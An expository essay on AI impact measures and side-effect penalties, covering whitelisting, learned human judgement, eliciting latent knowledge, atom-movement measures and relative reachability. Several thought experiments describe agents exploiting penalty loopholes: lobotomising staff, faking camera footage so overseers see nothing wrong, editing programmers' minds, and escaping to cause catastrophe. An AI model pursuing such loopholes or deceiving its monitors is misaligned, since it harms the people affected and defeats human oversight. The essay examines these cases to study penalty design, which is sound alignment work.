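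Turner tested the method in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of at most five by five squares. The agents had to reach a goal square quickly, and nothing in their reward discouraged breaking objects. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the whitelisting agent completed every level without breaking anything, and at higher noise it failed no more than ten levels. Turner simulated the object classifier instead of training one, and gave each object's true class a probability of about 0.8, with some random variation. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can work if an agent has a suitable set of classes and a fairly reliable classifier, which ontology identification would have to supply.

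Turner acknowledged this dependence. He assumed that the world divides into separate objects, that the agent need not recognise a forest and its trees at the same time, and that the ontology stays fixed. He also described how the method could fail if the ontology changed. Suppose the whitelist doesn't permit an agent to turn a floor into loose tiles. If the agent comes to see the intact floor as a collection of tiles, pulling them up changes no object's class and incurs no penalty. In a later post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he observed that the phrase "side effects" depends on a goal, which makes an effect a side effect, and on an ontology, which divides change into separate effects.

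The choice of classes can also leave out harms. In Turner's example, a strong magnet wipes a hard drive, which is still a hard drive afterwards. Similarly, an agent that lobotomises a patient classifies the patient as a person both before and after the operation, so the penalty is zero. Designers could add classes for alert and passive people and leave the change between them off the whitelist, but the agent would then be penalised for giving someone a sedative before surgery. If the designers permitted that change, the agent could sedate the staff without penalty. Turner raised a similar question about a rival method from Satinder Singh's laboratory, which lists the features of the environment that an agent may change. If the agent may open a door, he asked, where is the line between open and closed when the door is unlocked or slightly ajar?

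The agent also has to generalise from the changes it has seen. One commenter pointed out that permission to paint any tile any colour would need a separate entry for each pair of colours, and the training videos won't show them all. If the agent generalises from a few examples, it might also conclude that because it may turn a red traffic light green, it may turn a green one red. Turner's suggested refinement replaces the classes with points in a latent space, a learned map on which similar objects lie close together. The cost of changing an object from z₁ to z₂ is then the distance to the nearest permitted change:

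cost = min [d(z₁, start) + d(z₂, end)]

Here d is the distance between two points, start and end are the points before and after a permitted change, and the minimum is taken over the whitelist. Painting a tile an unlisted colour would incur a small penalty because it resembles something the agent has seen. Turner admitted that he could not see how to get sensible generalisation in the traffic-light case and did not know how serious the problem was. For lobotomising, the penalty would depend on how far apart the map places an alert technician and a passive one. A map learned from photographs might place them very close together.

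A whitelisting agent has a further reason to make people passive. As Turner described it, the penalty also applies to changes that other people cause, so the agent benefits from preventing those changes. He called such an agent clingy. The easiest way to stop people from breaking things might be to put the things, or the people, in protected stasis. In reply to a commenter, he predicted that an agent set to cure cancer would probably cure the patients and then put them in stasis. The commenter had suggested penalising the agent only for changes that would not have happened under the null action. Turner thought this insufficient, because people respond to what the agent does and the agent would still be penalised for their responses. He expected whitelisting to help with short-term and medium-term safety but doubted that it would work for much more capable agents.

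Another commenter thought that most of the difficulty lay in ontology identification. Given a reliable map from its model to concepts that people understand, the agent could list the effects of a plan and score them before acting. A third commenter doubted that the scoring would work. An agent told to make money could invent and sell useful gadgets, or it could hack a bank, run a Ponzi scheme or sell a weapon design to terrorists. All of these plans have large effects, and the commenter did not see how to separate the good ones from the bad without a full account of what people value. The proposer replied that the score could be conservative, making the agent reluctant either to cause a disputed effect or to prevent it. That might be enough for an agent that can leave disputed cases alone, but a doctor's assistant cannot avoid the choice when asked whether to freeze a dying patient.

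## Learning the harms from human judgement and human text

People can usually recognise a killing, even though their definitions of it fail. A commenter on Arbital's article about low impact proposes using this ability. For each variable in its world-model, the agent would predict whether a person, if asked, would call changing that variable problematic, and it would avoid the changes it expected people to object to. Its designers would not have to define death or personhood.

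Much of the information the agent would need already exists as text. Court judgements, medical notes, novels and family arguments about life support show how people apply words such as "kill" to particular cases, including cases nobody foresaw when defining those words. A model that predicted ordinary readers' judgements well would classify heart surgery and the freezing of healthy staff correctly without a definition of death. It would also predict the readers' horror at mass infertility.

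Archived copies of the discussion don't name the commenter. The views resemble those of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on other Arbital articles in 2016, but that doesn't prove he wrote them. The commenter prefers learning because it has a better track record than working things out by hand, it fits existing AI systems, and low impact seems unlikely to have a clean theoretical definition. In a similar comment elsewhere on Arbital, the agent is ordered to paint all cars pink. It would take the order as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and it would learn from the user's rejections that plans with huge side effects are unwelcome.

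### When the agent cannot predict the answer

An agent that is bad at predicting human judgements should become more cautious under this proposal. It would suspect that people might object to changes in many variables, so it would leave them alone.

Let R be the number of objections the agent expects, found by adding up the probability of an objection to each change a plan makes. Suppose the drug trial in the laboratory changes 20 things, and an inexperienced agent gives each change a 10 per cent chance of drawing an objection. R is then 2. With μ at 1, the trial scores 0.90 − 2 = −1.10, and the agent waits. If it later learns that 19 of the changes are harmless and that the last has a 2 per cent chance of drawing an objection, R falls to 0.02 and the trial scores 0.88. The agent therefore waits when it doesn't know whether its changes are harmful, whereas a hand-written clause that fails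 to identify any staff returns zero and lets the agent proceed.

This protection works only if the agent is uncertain where it is ignorant. If every calm person an agent has seen was unharmed, it may be wrongly confident that calm people are always unharmed. Christiano (2016) comments on a related example, in which an agent has to make a safe burrito. Its designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin to the training examples and label it as bad, but then they would have to think of every poison. They would prefer a conservative learner, which would stay close to the good burritos it had seen, none of which contained toxin. The learner would still need a measure of closeness that puts a poisoned burrito far from the good ones, even though they look the same.

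The commenter on low impact also argues that a learned judge would do at least as well as a separate measure of impact. Suppose the agent can learn which changes are big but not which are important, and that 1 per cent of big changes are important. It could then give every big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. A reasonable learner would predict at least that well, because it will use a measure of bigness if one is useful.

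Predicting well on average may not be enough to choose a safe plan. If killing the staff is one big change and the trial involves none, μ must be above 8 for a penalty of 0.01 per big change to outweigh the 0.08 that the agent gains by killing them. If the trial also involves one big change, no value of μ will make the agent prefer the trial. The commenter recognises a similar danger, that a predictor might find a strategy that does better in simple environments but generalises worse. The commenter worries most about the shift from a weak agent proposing dumb plans to a smarter one proposing plans optimised to look low-impact.

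The reply is probably by Eliezer Yudkowsky, since its writer mentions editing the article and Arbital names Yudkowsky as the article's creator. He doubts that anyone can teach an agent the whole category of things to avoid while leaving it free to do something large and useful. He also expects the agent to flag far more changes than people can examine. In his example, ten people can each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440. If the agent ranks a catastrophic act 1,000th on its list, nobody will look at it that day. Using his figures together with the commenter's, if 1 per cent of 1,000 flagged changes are important and the ranking is no better than chance, the team will find four or five of the ten important ones.

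The two also disagree about how well people need to understand the judge. Yudkowsky compares a learned notion of impact to an image classifier that the right pattern of static can fool. The notion might work until the agent gained new options and then fail on one that nobody had tested. In the other Arbital discussion, his opponent calls it an empirical question which of these problems learning can solve. Yudkowsky answers that the experiments might not settle it in time, since a toy system could pass just because its test problems resemble its training problems. He does not object to pursuing both approaches in parallel. Nobody can test a hand-written measure on a superhuman agent either, but people can at least read it and reason about it.

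On the alignment research podcast AXRP (2021), AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna described a compromise in which designers build human preferences into an impact measure, either through the representation it uses or through the weights it gives to the options an agent can still reach. She granted that this might be no easier than learning human values in general. She was unsure, but thought one advantage might be that the reward function would have an explicit, interpretable part for low impact. If that part were a large neural network, people would know where to look but would still have to work out what it computed.

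### What people would say and what is true

A person can't judge whether an agent may raise variable 48,113 from 0.2 to 0.7 without knowing what that change means. Someone first has to describe the change in words, such as "the technician stops breathing", or turn the predicted outcome into a picture. Writing the description requires the translation that ontology identification was supposed to provide, and the picture may not show the harm.

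In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, posed this difficulty as a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its example, an AI system controls a vault that holds a diamond. The system's predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show if the system carries out a plan. To forecast well, the predictor may have to represent things the cameras won't show, such as a thief taking the diamond and leaving a photograph of it in front of the lens. The designers train another program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

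A reporter could pass this training either by translating what the predictor represents about the diamond or by working out what a person watching the video would say. The two methods give the same answers whenever people can see what has happened, so both fit the training examples, but they give different answers when the thief uses the photograph. Preferring simple programs might not help, because translating the calculations of a huge predictor could take a more complicated program than imitating a viewer. Ordinary training might still produce a reporter that translates, but nobody has shown that it must.

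The same ambiguity can give an agent a reason to hide harm. In the laboratory, let R be the probability that people would object after watching a video of the predicted outcome, and keep μ at 1. The agent can lobotomise the staff openly, or lobotomise them and make the cameras show a normal working day.

| Plan | Task utility | Predicted chance of an objection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the trial | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
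| Lobotomise the staff openly | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Lobotomise the staff and fake the video | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The agent chooses to lobotomise the staff and fake the video. Without a penalty, it would have had no reason to prefer the faked video to the real one. The prediction in the last row is also accurate, because people would say that nothing was wrong.

The designers must also specify who answers and when. As with consent to surgery, the answer has to come from people as they were before the agent acted, and they must have been told everything relevant about the outcome. But that has to include what the agent did, which the agent must identify in its own model. More cameras would make deception harder but wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent that can predict the viewers can also predict which cameras they will check.

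A solution to ELK would let designers teach factual concepts and leave value judgements to people. The reporter would answer questions such as "Is she breathing?" and "Can she still plan her week?", and people would decide whether the outcome was acceptable. This suits disputed cases, such as software copies, because people could learn the facts and then debate the case. Even a perfect account of human preferences would use human concepts, which somebody would still have to find in the agent's model.

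### Extending a concept beyond the examples

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, written in response to ELK, asks whether any method could learn a concept from easy cases and come with a guarantee of safety. It considers a factual question that has a yes-or-no answer in every case in some set, C. People can answer it perfectly in a smaller set of easy cases, E₀. The method trains a reporter on E₀, and the post asks for two guarantees:

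- The reporter is conservative, which means that it never answers yes when the truth is no. It may answer no when the truth is yes.
- The reporter is helpful, which means that it answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

For an impact penalty, the question would have to be "Are all the staff unharmed?", and the penalty would apply unless the answer is yes. If the question were "Has the agent harmed anyone?", a conservative reporter would never report harm that hadn't happened, but it could fail to report that the agent had killed many people.

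In one of the post's examples, the predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and the reporter has to say whether an essay is about astrology. The easy cases are essays that use only a child's vocabulary. The reporter could be a simple rule that answers yes if a certain neuron in the predictor is active at any point in the translation. This rule meets both requirements if it is never wrong when it answers yes and it answers yes for at least one essay in adult vocabulary.

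The argument then applies the method repeatedly:

1. Train a reporter on E₀. Because it is helpful, it answers yes in some case outside E₀. Because it is conservative, that answer is correct.
2. Add the new case to the easy set with its correct label, which gives a larger set, E₁.
3. Train a new predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the method on E₁ to get E₂. Keep every reporter and answer yes whenever any of them does. None of them ever gives a false yes, so the combination doesn't either.
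4. Continue for as long as some predictor performs a calculation that the method can use. If such a predictor exists for every easy set smaller than C, the process has no stopping point short of C.

A method that promised to extend a concept only slightly beyond its examples would then seem able to extend it as far as needed. The post argues that this is too good to be true, because people use their values when they extend a concept to unfamiliar cases. It describes a paragliding event where the organisers separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence, and the organisers had to decide which group to put them in. Several ways of extending the categories fitted the facts, and the organisers chose one that suited their purposes.

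In the discussion, the author adds the case of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. A diamond treated the same way would be just as good as before. The training examples might show that moving or rotating a dog or a diamond is harmless, but they wouldn't show that reflection is harmless only for the diamond. A powerful predictor could foresee that the dog will starve. But the reporter would still have to treat the ability to eat as part of being healthy, and someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not have thought to teach it that.

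The post concludes that the method must either recognise where to stop extending a concept or extend it indefinitely, and that both seem to require information about human values that the factual training examples did not contain. It therefore conjectures that no method can offer both guarantees from a finite and narrow set of examples, but describes this as unproven.

Several readers found gaps. One pointed out that a process can improve forever without covering every case. Suppose a reporter handles only essays of up to 100,000 characters, and each round lets it ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. Every round adds new cases, but the reporter will never handle a longer essay made of words. The author accepted this and suggested requiring each round to handle a fixed share of the remaining cases. If the share were half, about 0.1 per cent of the cases would remain after ten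 rounds. This requirement is much stronger than adding one new case per round.

Others objected that a program gains no information from labels it generated itself. The author agreed that nothing can beat the best possible inference from the original examples, but replied that the rounds might be steps in working out that inference. This reply seems correct but incomplete. A finite set of examples can support a rule with infinitely many applications, as in arithmetic, so covering many cases is not suspicious in itself. But it would be surprising if the examples settled questions that depend on what people care about.

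The process also depends on perfect labels. If each round independently has a 99 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that 100 rounds are all correct is about 37 per cent. The author suggested training several predictors on different kinds of sensor data and accepting only the answers on which they agree. A critic replied that no two kinds of sensor data are completely independent, so the predictors could make the same mistake. A method could instead become less confident as it moved away from the original examples, which removes the paradox but also means the designers lose their guarantee.

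A reader raised what looks like the most damaging objection. The post defines C as a set of cases with objective answers, but its puzzle about values relies on cases where people have to decide what the question means, and those cases don't belong in C. If C excludes them, a method could reach all of C without settling any question of value. If C includes them, there is little reason to expect that a suitable predictor will always exist, so the fourth step fails.

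Another reply, more important for an agent that can choose its plans, is that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" as well as yes and no, and the agent could restrict itself to plans with a clear yes. People can be sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. The author answered that the mirrored dog would look like a clear case to someone who didn't know about mirror-image molecules, so recognising ambiguity also requires some understanding of what people value. A defender thought that a limited extension beyond the examples would still be safe, starting with whatever follows logically from them. For the laboratory, that might be enough to approve a routine trial, and the agent could leave the rest alone.

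### Whether different systems form the same concepts

The reporter's job would be easier if the agent's model already contained concepts close to human ones. An agent that predicts chemical reactions well may have something like the concept of an electron. It seems less likely to have a counterpart of "easy to understand", which depends partly on how human minds work. An agent that has to predict people, though, needs some model of what they find easy, what they want and what they call harm. It could represent those things accurately as facts about people without using them to direct its own behaviour.

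John Wentworth and David Lorell have studied when one system's concepts must be translatable into another's. They use the term natural latent for a variable that meets two conditions. Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂:

- Once the variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- The variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose that two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but have different internal models. One model has a variable Λ that meets the first condition, and the other has a variable Γ that meets the second. Then Λ determines Γ. If Γ were still uncertain once Λ was known, looking at X₁ would reveal Γ, and because X₂ also determines Γ, this would give new information about X₂. The first condition rules that out. If both variables meet both conditions, the agents can translate between Λ and Γ in either direction, even if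 their models differ in other respects.

In an ordinary laboratory, whether a technician is alive comes fairly close to meeting the second condition, because a pulse monitor or a thermal camera alone would show it. It meets the first condition less well, since exercise raises both her pulse and her temperature, so real cases need a version of the result that tolerates small errors. The concept also fits the conditions less well in disputed cases. If the technician is frozen, neither instrument can show whether she should count as dead. Most observations of her may not show whether an agent persuaded her honestly or manipulated her, so two systems are not guaranteed to have matching variables for that distinction.

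Designers also have to work out which variable to use, because the theorem guarantees only that a translation of some variables exists. If an agent controls both instruments, "the readings look normal" can be inferred from either of them just as well as "she is alive" could before. A designer who searched the model for a variable that can be inferred from either instrument might find the one for the appearance of health.

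### Knowing about a harm and avoiding it

Language models have made the knowledge half of this problem look much easier than it did during the Arbital discussions. A model trained on human text can identify from a description that a plan kills people, or explain why a family would object to it. Designers could in principle use its answers as R, without writing any definitions. The answers are in ordinary language, so nobody needs to search the model's internal calculations for them. But they depend on the description, and if it omits the faked video, the model may approve the plan.

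According to an older argument, an agent can understand what people want without acting on it. Designers set the agent's goal while it is still too simple to understand their intentions. When it later becomes able to understand them, it will judge any change to its goal by the goal it already has, so it may know exactly what its designers meant and have no reason to care. Language models weaken one premise of this argument, because they can learn a great deal about human judgements before anyone trains them to pursue tasks. Designers can then refer to a concept the model has already learned, but they still have to make the agent's choices depend on it.

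In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett considers whether GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, might predict human morality without caring about it, or might be lying about its motives. He accepts that both are possible, but thinks it more plausible that good behaviour generalises from training as other properties of these models do. That is a reasonable reading of a model that behaves well across many ordinary conversations. But such behaviour is weaker evidence about an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan, because that agent will tend to find whatever mistakes its judge makes.

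Suppose a judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who tested it on 300 harmful plans would have about a 97 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. An agent that considered a million harmful plans would find about 100 that the judge approved, and if any of them scored better on the task than the safe plans did, it would choose one. The judge's accuracy on plans that people think of is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the plan that the agent selects.

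To separate what an agent knows about harm from whether it acts on that knowledge, an experimenter would have to measure both in the same agent. The agent would first complete tasks in which the quickest method causes some damage. The experimenter would then show it a full description of each outcome and ask whether people would object. Suppose the agent caused 20 harms and recognised 18 of them when asked. Teaching it more about human judgement could prevent at most the other two. To prevent the 18, the designers would have to change how the agent chooses actions, for example by giving predicted objections more weight in its objective. They would also need to check that the agent could recognise the harms while planning, since it may notice a consequence in a finished description that it never considered beforehand.

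## Measuring change in the world without naming any harm

An agent that changes little in the world also changes little that people care about. If designers could rely on that, they would not have to define killing or teach an agent what people object to. They could measure how far the agent moves the world from its baseline and penalise the total. The hope, as Arbital describes it, is that "few side effects" might be a simple idea that an agent could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas "few bad side effects" has no simple core because "bad" depends on values. On AXRP, Krakovna described the aim as a minimal kind of value alignment, in which the agent might not do exactly what people want but at least wouldn't turn everything into paperclips.

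The argument works only if the measure gives a large number to every change that matters. Otherwise the total can be small even when a catastrophe occurs. In the laboratory example, the measure must score both killing and lobotomising higher than the drug trial.

### Counting the variables an action affects

The simplest measure counts the variables in the agent's model that end up different from what they would have been under the null action. It assumes a model that divides the world into variables and records how they affect one another.

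The number of changed variables depends on how finely the model divides the world. If the model has one variable for each technician and one for each test tube, lobotomising five staff changes five variables, while a trial that fills 200 test tubes changes 200. The agent then prefers the lobotomies at every value of μ. A model with a variable for each nerve cell could reverse that preference, but nobody would have chosen the model for that reason.

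Once the agent's model is detailed enough to include the faint gravitational effects of a twitching thumb, every action affects every variable. If there are N variables, every plan except waiting has a count of N and so receives the same penalty, μN. The agent kills or lobotomises the staff if μN is below 0.98 and waits if it is higher, so it doesn't run the trial at any value of μ.

### Gravel and surgery

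A designer could instead measure how much each thing changes, so that tiny gravitational effects on distant atoms add almost nothing. Arbital considers adding up the movement of all atoms, relative to where they would have been under the null action. Weighting each atom by its mass gives

R = Σ mᵢdᵢ

where mᵢ is the mass of atom i and dᵢ is the distance between where it ends up and where it would have been. The unit is the kilogram-metre.

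This formula assumes an ontology of atoms, which is why it returns zero for every plan once the agent's model contains only quarks. But it has trouble even while the agent believes in atoms. Suppose a lobotomy moves 10 grams of brain tissue by 1 centimetre:

0.01 kg × 0.01 m = 10⁻⁴ kg·m

Moving 10 tonnes of gravel 100 metres across a building site gives

10,000 kg × 100 m = 10⁶ kg·m

The gravel scores ten orders of magnitude higher, so by this measure an agent that lobotomised everyone on Earth would have a lower impact than a lorry driver making one delivery.

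Changing μ doesn't help, because μ multiplies both numbers. In the laboratory, the tissue moved in five lobotomies adds up to 5 × 10⁻⁴ kg·m, which is also the score for sliding one 10-gram test tube 5 centimetres along a bench. Any trial that involves more movement than that looks worse than the surgery. (The surgeon's hands and instruments would add to the score for lobotomising, but only because they are heavy. An agent that put a sedative in the coffee would avoid most of that.)

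A defender of the measure could reply that the operation's later consequences count too. If a 70-kilogram technician would have gone home, 10 kilometres away, but stays in her chair after the lobotomy, that evening's difference alone is 7 × 10⁵ kg·m, nearly as much as the gravel.

This reply is fair and closes most of the gap, but it does so by tracking where people are rather than what has happened to them. A lobotomised technician adds nothing to the measured change if her husband drives her home on time. A patient who recovers because of the new drug and flies 2,000 kilometres to see her family adds 1.4 × 10⁸ kg·m, 200 times as much as the technician does if she stays in her chair. The measure also doesn't distinguish damage from repair. Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, pointed out that it gives the same penalty for breaking a vase as for saving one that was about to break.

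A measure that counts later consequences must count them for every action. Weather is chaotic, so the air stirred when the agent moves a test tube will eventually change the weather everywhere. The atmosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. If the average parcel of air ends up 1,000 kilometres from where it would have been, R comes to 5 × 10²⁴ kg·m, and the technician's missed journey home is about one part in 10¹⁹ of that. Causing a hurricane on purpose then adds almost nothing to R, because the agent has already moved all the air. Arbital describes this result as permissiveness inside chaotic systems.

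One solution is to count only the changes that the agent can foresee. The agent can't predict where a particular parcel of air will go, whether or not it acts, so its average prediction is the same in both cases and its effect on the weather doesn't count. Armstrong and Levinstein make a similar argument using an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. Because the AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice instead of Bob and decides the election. They don't want to count this as high impact, because any small thing could have changed the result of an election that close.

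But a measure of foreseeable change depends on how well the agent predicts. One question raised on Arbital is whether such an agent could release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. Adding up small risks would partly deal with this, since a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for each of a thousand people is one expected death. It would not help with a danger the agent didn't foresee at all. An agent that became much better at forecasting the weather, meanwhile, would start to incur large penalties for ordinary actions.

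### A distance for every model

Arbital's next proposal tries to survive a change of ontology. Suppose that designers had a language for describing possible universes, and that every model written in it came with an obvious notion of distance between two outcomes. In a model made of atoms, the distance would depend on the movement of atoms. In a model made of quarks, the same component of the agent's objective would measure the movement of quarks. It would also work on cruder models, such as positions on a chessboard, so that designers could watch the penalty operating early in the agent's development. The penalty for a policy π is then proportional to

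E[d(outcome of π, outcome of doing nothing)]

where d is the distance in whatever model the agent currently uses, and E is the expected value.

This proposal doesn't assume atoms, but it does assume that each model has one natural distance, and Arbital says only that d should obey the standard rules for distances. Those rules are far too weak, because they allow a distance that is 0 when two outcomes are identical and 1 when they differ at all, which brings back the flat penalty for doing anything.

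It is also not obvious how to keep the scale the same when the model changes. A carbon-12 atom contains 36 quarks, so a plain sum of distances moved would become 36 times as large when the agent switched from atoms to quarks. If the penalty for the trial used to be 0.05, it would now be 1.8, and the agent would stop working. Weighting by mass is worse, because the quarks' own masses account for only about 1 per cent of a proton's mass (most of the rest is energy). R would fall to roughly a hundredth of its old value, and the agent would become less cautious. Someone has to decide what should stay constant across the two models, which is again a question about how to carry a goal from one ontology to another.

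Arbital then accepts this distance measure for the sake of argument and considers an agent told to cure cancer with minimum impact. The agent might reduce the distance from the baseline by killing enough people to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would have been. It might also do so by editing its programmers' minds so that they behave as if it had done nothing, or by spreading across galaxies to hold everything outside human bodies close to the expected course.

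One fix is for the penalty to exempt the consequences of completing the task, such as fewer deaths from cancer. But if the task is to paint cars pink, this exempts both people noticing that their cars are pink and the paint continuing to replicate after the job is done. Arbital suggests that aiming for typical consequences might separate the two without mentioning values, since most ways of painting a car lead people to notice and only a few lead to the paint eating bystanders. However, if people told an agent to shut down a nuclear power station, they would want it to err on the side of preventing a release of radioactivity, not to aim for a typical amount.

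Arbital suggests a more modest use of the measure, which is to sort a plan's consequences by size so that people can check the large ones. This would catch the replicating paint but might miss the lobotomies, because the atomic measure would rank them far down the list, below the gravel.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein would choose a huge number of unrelated variables, rather than try to measure everything, and penalise the agent for changing the probabilities of their values. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligent agent would take millions, if not billions, of such variables. Armstrong's earlier version in *The mathematics of reduced impact* had "twenty (million)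 questions", including how many pictures of funny cats people view each minute.

Let V be a complete list of answers, X the event that the agent's start signal arrives, and ¬X the event that something blocks it. One version of the penalty is

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all possible lists of answers. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude variables that depend too directly on X. The agent's own electricity consumption would give it away, but the consumption of the whole county might not.

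In Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, the variables don't need exact definitions. A designer could define the Shanghai closing numbers as the signal on a certain wire. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire might carry noise, but this wouldn't matter, because the variable would still group similar worlds together. Designers would rely on a vast number of rough pointers instead of a few correct definitions, so losing one pointer would barely weaken the penalty. The agent still has to find the wire in its model, however, and if a new model disabled most of the pointers at once, the penalty R would drop towards zero. The choice of variables is also not arbitrary, since Lindner and colleagues observe that Armstrong and Levinstein emphasised the need for a semantically meaningful description of the world.

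Armstrong and Levinstein designed the method to catch an agent before it makes sweeping changes to the world. It may do that and still fail to detect a local crime. Five lobotomies in one laboratory, for example, need not affect Dhaka, the South Pole or Io. A designer could add a question about whether the laboratory's staff are still alert, but that would be naming the harm.

Taking the maximum makes the penalty for local changes even smaller. Suppose there are only 20 independent yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely for each. Each of the 1,048,576 possible lists of answers has a probability of about one in a million. If the agent makes one answer certain, half of the lists double in probability and the other half become impossible, so R is only about one in a million. If the agent fixes all 20 answers, R is almost 1. With a billion questions, the penalty for controlling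 a single answer would be too small to matter. Halving the sum of the changes over all lists would give 0.5 for the single answer, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention softer versions of the maximum. R can't exceed 1 with either the maximum or the halved sum, although their general framework calls for a penalty without a limit.

Armstrong also conceded in the earlier post that an agent might be able to hack all the measurements, taking over the cosmos while keeping the readings steady. Eliezer Yudkowsky's stronger objection, made in the comments, was that the penalty would itself cause drastic action. The agent would release nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the world back onto its expected path. Another commenter replied that the agent can always do nothing, so an agent whose task is worth at most 1 will never accept an expected penalty above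 1. The reply is correct, but it rules out the nanotechnology only if the penalty stays above 1 even when the nanotechnology puts all the measured answers back where they were.

Yudkowsky then described an AI that only answers questions. Someone asks whether a program will halt, and seeing the word "yes" makes them sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Realising this, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. The other commenter answered that hurricanes depend on so many random events that one sneeze doesn't change the probability of a hurricane, and that the penalty compares probabilities according to the agent's beliefs. That seems a good answer for sneezes, but it doesn't cover effects that the agent can predict, such as the lives that a new drug will save.

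Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring how easily someone in the future could detect that the agent had been on. An ideal observer would receive more and more data about the world 50 years from now, in random order. The agent had little impact if the observer needs a great deal of data before the evidence favours one answer by ten to one. (In their printed formula, R is the share of the data that the observer needs, which rises as the agent becomes harder to detect, so a penalty would have to fall as R rises.) This method requires no list of important variables, only data about the future and an observer who can interpret it. They introduce the idea with a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record, and they therefore call his or her impact very low. By the same reasoning, murdering that Londoner would also count as very low impact if all traces of the murder had disappeared.

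### States the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options. For any two states of the world, x and y, they define the reachability of y from x as the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve. N is the number of steps it takes to get there, and γ is a number just below 1, or exactly 1 if delay doesn't matter. A state that the agent can never reach gets 0. If γ is 0.99 and mending a broken vase takes ten steps, the state with a mended vase gets about 0.90, so breaking the vase still costs something. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

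R = (1/|S|) Σ max[reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0]

Here S is the set of all states, |S| is its size, c is the current state, and b is the baseline state. Because the formula takes the larger of the difference and zero, it penalizes the agent for losing options but not for gaining them.

They compared relative reachability with a simpler penalty for making the baseline state itself hard to reach. In one test, an agent in a small grid must push a box aside to get to a goal. The shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. Neither push lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simpler penalty therefore reaches its maximum both times, and the agent takes the short route, as it does with no penalty. Relative reachability penalizes the corner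 more, since the agent loses every state in which the box is somewhere else. On a scale where the short route scores 0 and the safe route scores 1, agents with this penalty averaged close to 1 over 20 runs with different random seeds.

The experiment supports the idea that irreversible changes differ in size and that counting lost states can rank them. It gives less guidance on choosing μ. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one with the best average score on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. Someone who had such a measure for the real world would have little need for an impact penalty.

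The ontology here is the set of states, S. In the grid, a state is an arrangement of a few objects, and the researchers wrote the list. Barnett (2019) notes in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* that every action outside the grid is irreversible in some sense. Turner made the same point using entropy. Even with unlimited computing power and a perfect simulator, an agent could not count on returning the universe to exactly the same configuration. If S contains every arrangement of particles, nearly any action loses nearly all of the states that waiting would have left open. Designers would have to group arrangements, and the measure could detect a lobotomy only if they put alert and passive people in different groups.

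Suppose they do, and describe the laboratory with 20 independent yes-or-no features, including whether each of the five technicians is alert and whether each of five test kits is unused. This gives 1,048,576 possible states. If γ is 1 and the agent can initially reach every state, permanently fixing any one feature makes half of them unreachable, so R is 0.5. Lobotomising one technician therefore scores 0.5, and so does using up one test kit. Lobotomising all five technicians scores 31/32, or about 0.97, as does using up all five kits. The measure counts the lost states correctly, but it treats a technician and a test kit as equally important.

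Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, learned from human feedback, because people value some states far more than others. (They also acknowledge that the exact calculation, which compares every pair of states, is impractical for anything much more complex than a grid.) With weights, the agent could rank the technician above the test kit, but it would then be learning what people care about. On AXRP, Krakovna said that a useful impact measure independent of values is probably not possible. She gave Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The splash is the same whatever the water, but the loss matters only if the water was special in some way.

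In the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, the user Vaniver argues that splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts don't depend on each other. Vaniver expects impact measures to be part of how someone would implement a solution to alignment, but doesn't expect separate work on them to bring that solution closer. That may be too strong for relative reachability, since even a rough set of weights might stop an agent from doing something irreversible to a whole city. But it fits the history of these measures, in which each repair brings back some judgement about what matters.

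### Stars that nobody can reach

Turner later argued that measuring the state of the world is the wrong starting point. If something rearranged stars so distant that nobody will ever reach them, the state of the universe would change enormously, but it would make no difference to anyone. A measure that multiplies mass by distance moved gives 2 × 10³⁰ kilogram-metres for moving a star with the mass of the Sun by 1 metre, and 10⁻⁴ for the tissue moved in a lobotomy. In Turner's view, people judge how impactful something is by how big a deal it is for them, not by how different it makes the world. He explains being a big deal for someone as changing how well they can get what they want.

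Turner supports this with a smaller thought experiment. He asks readers to pretend they have no idea what anything is made of and to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, then to remember their physics and imagine the bonus again. He predicts that it will feel equally important both times, which would be odd if the feeling came from adding up changes in atoms. He accepts that something must be physically different for an event to have an impact, but most physical differences have none.

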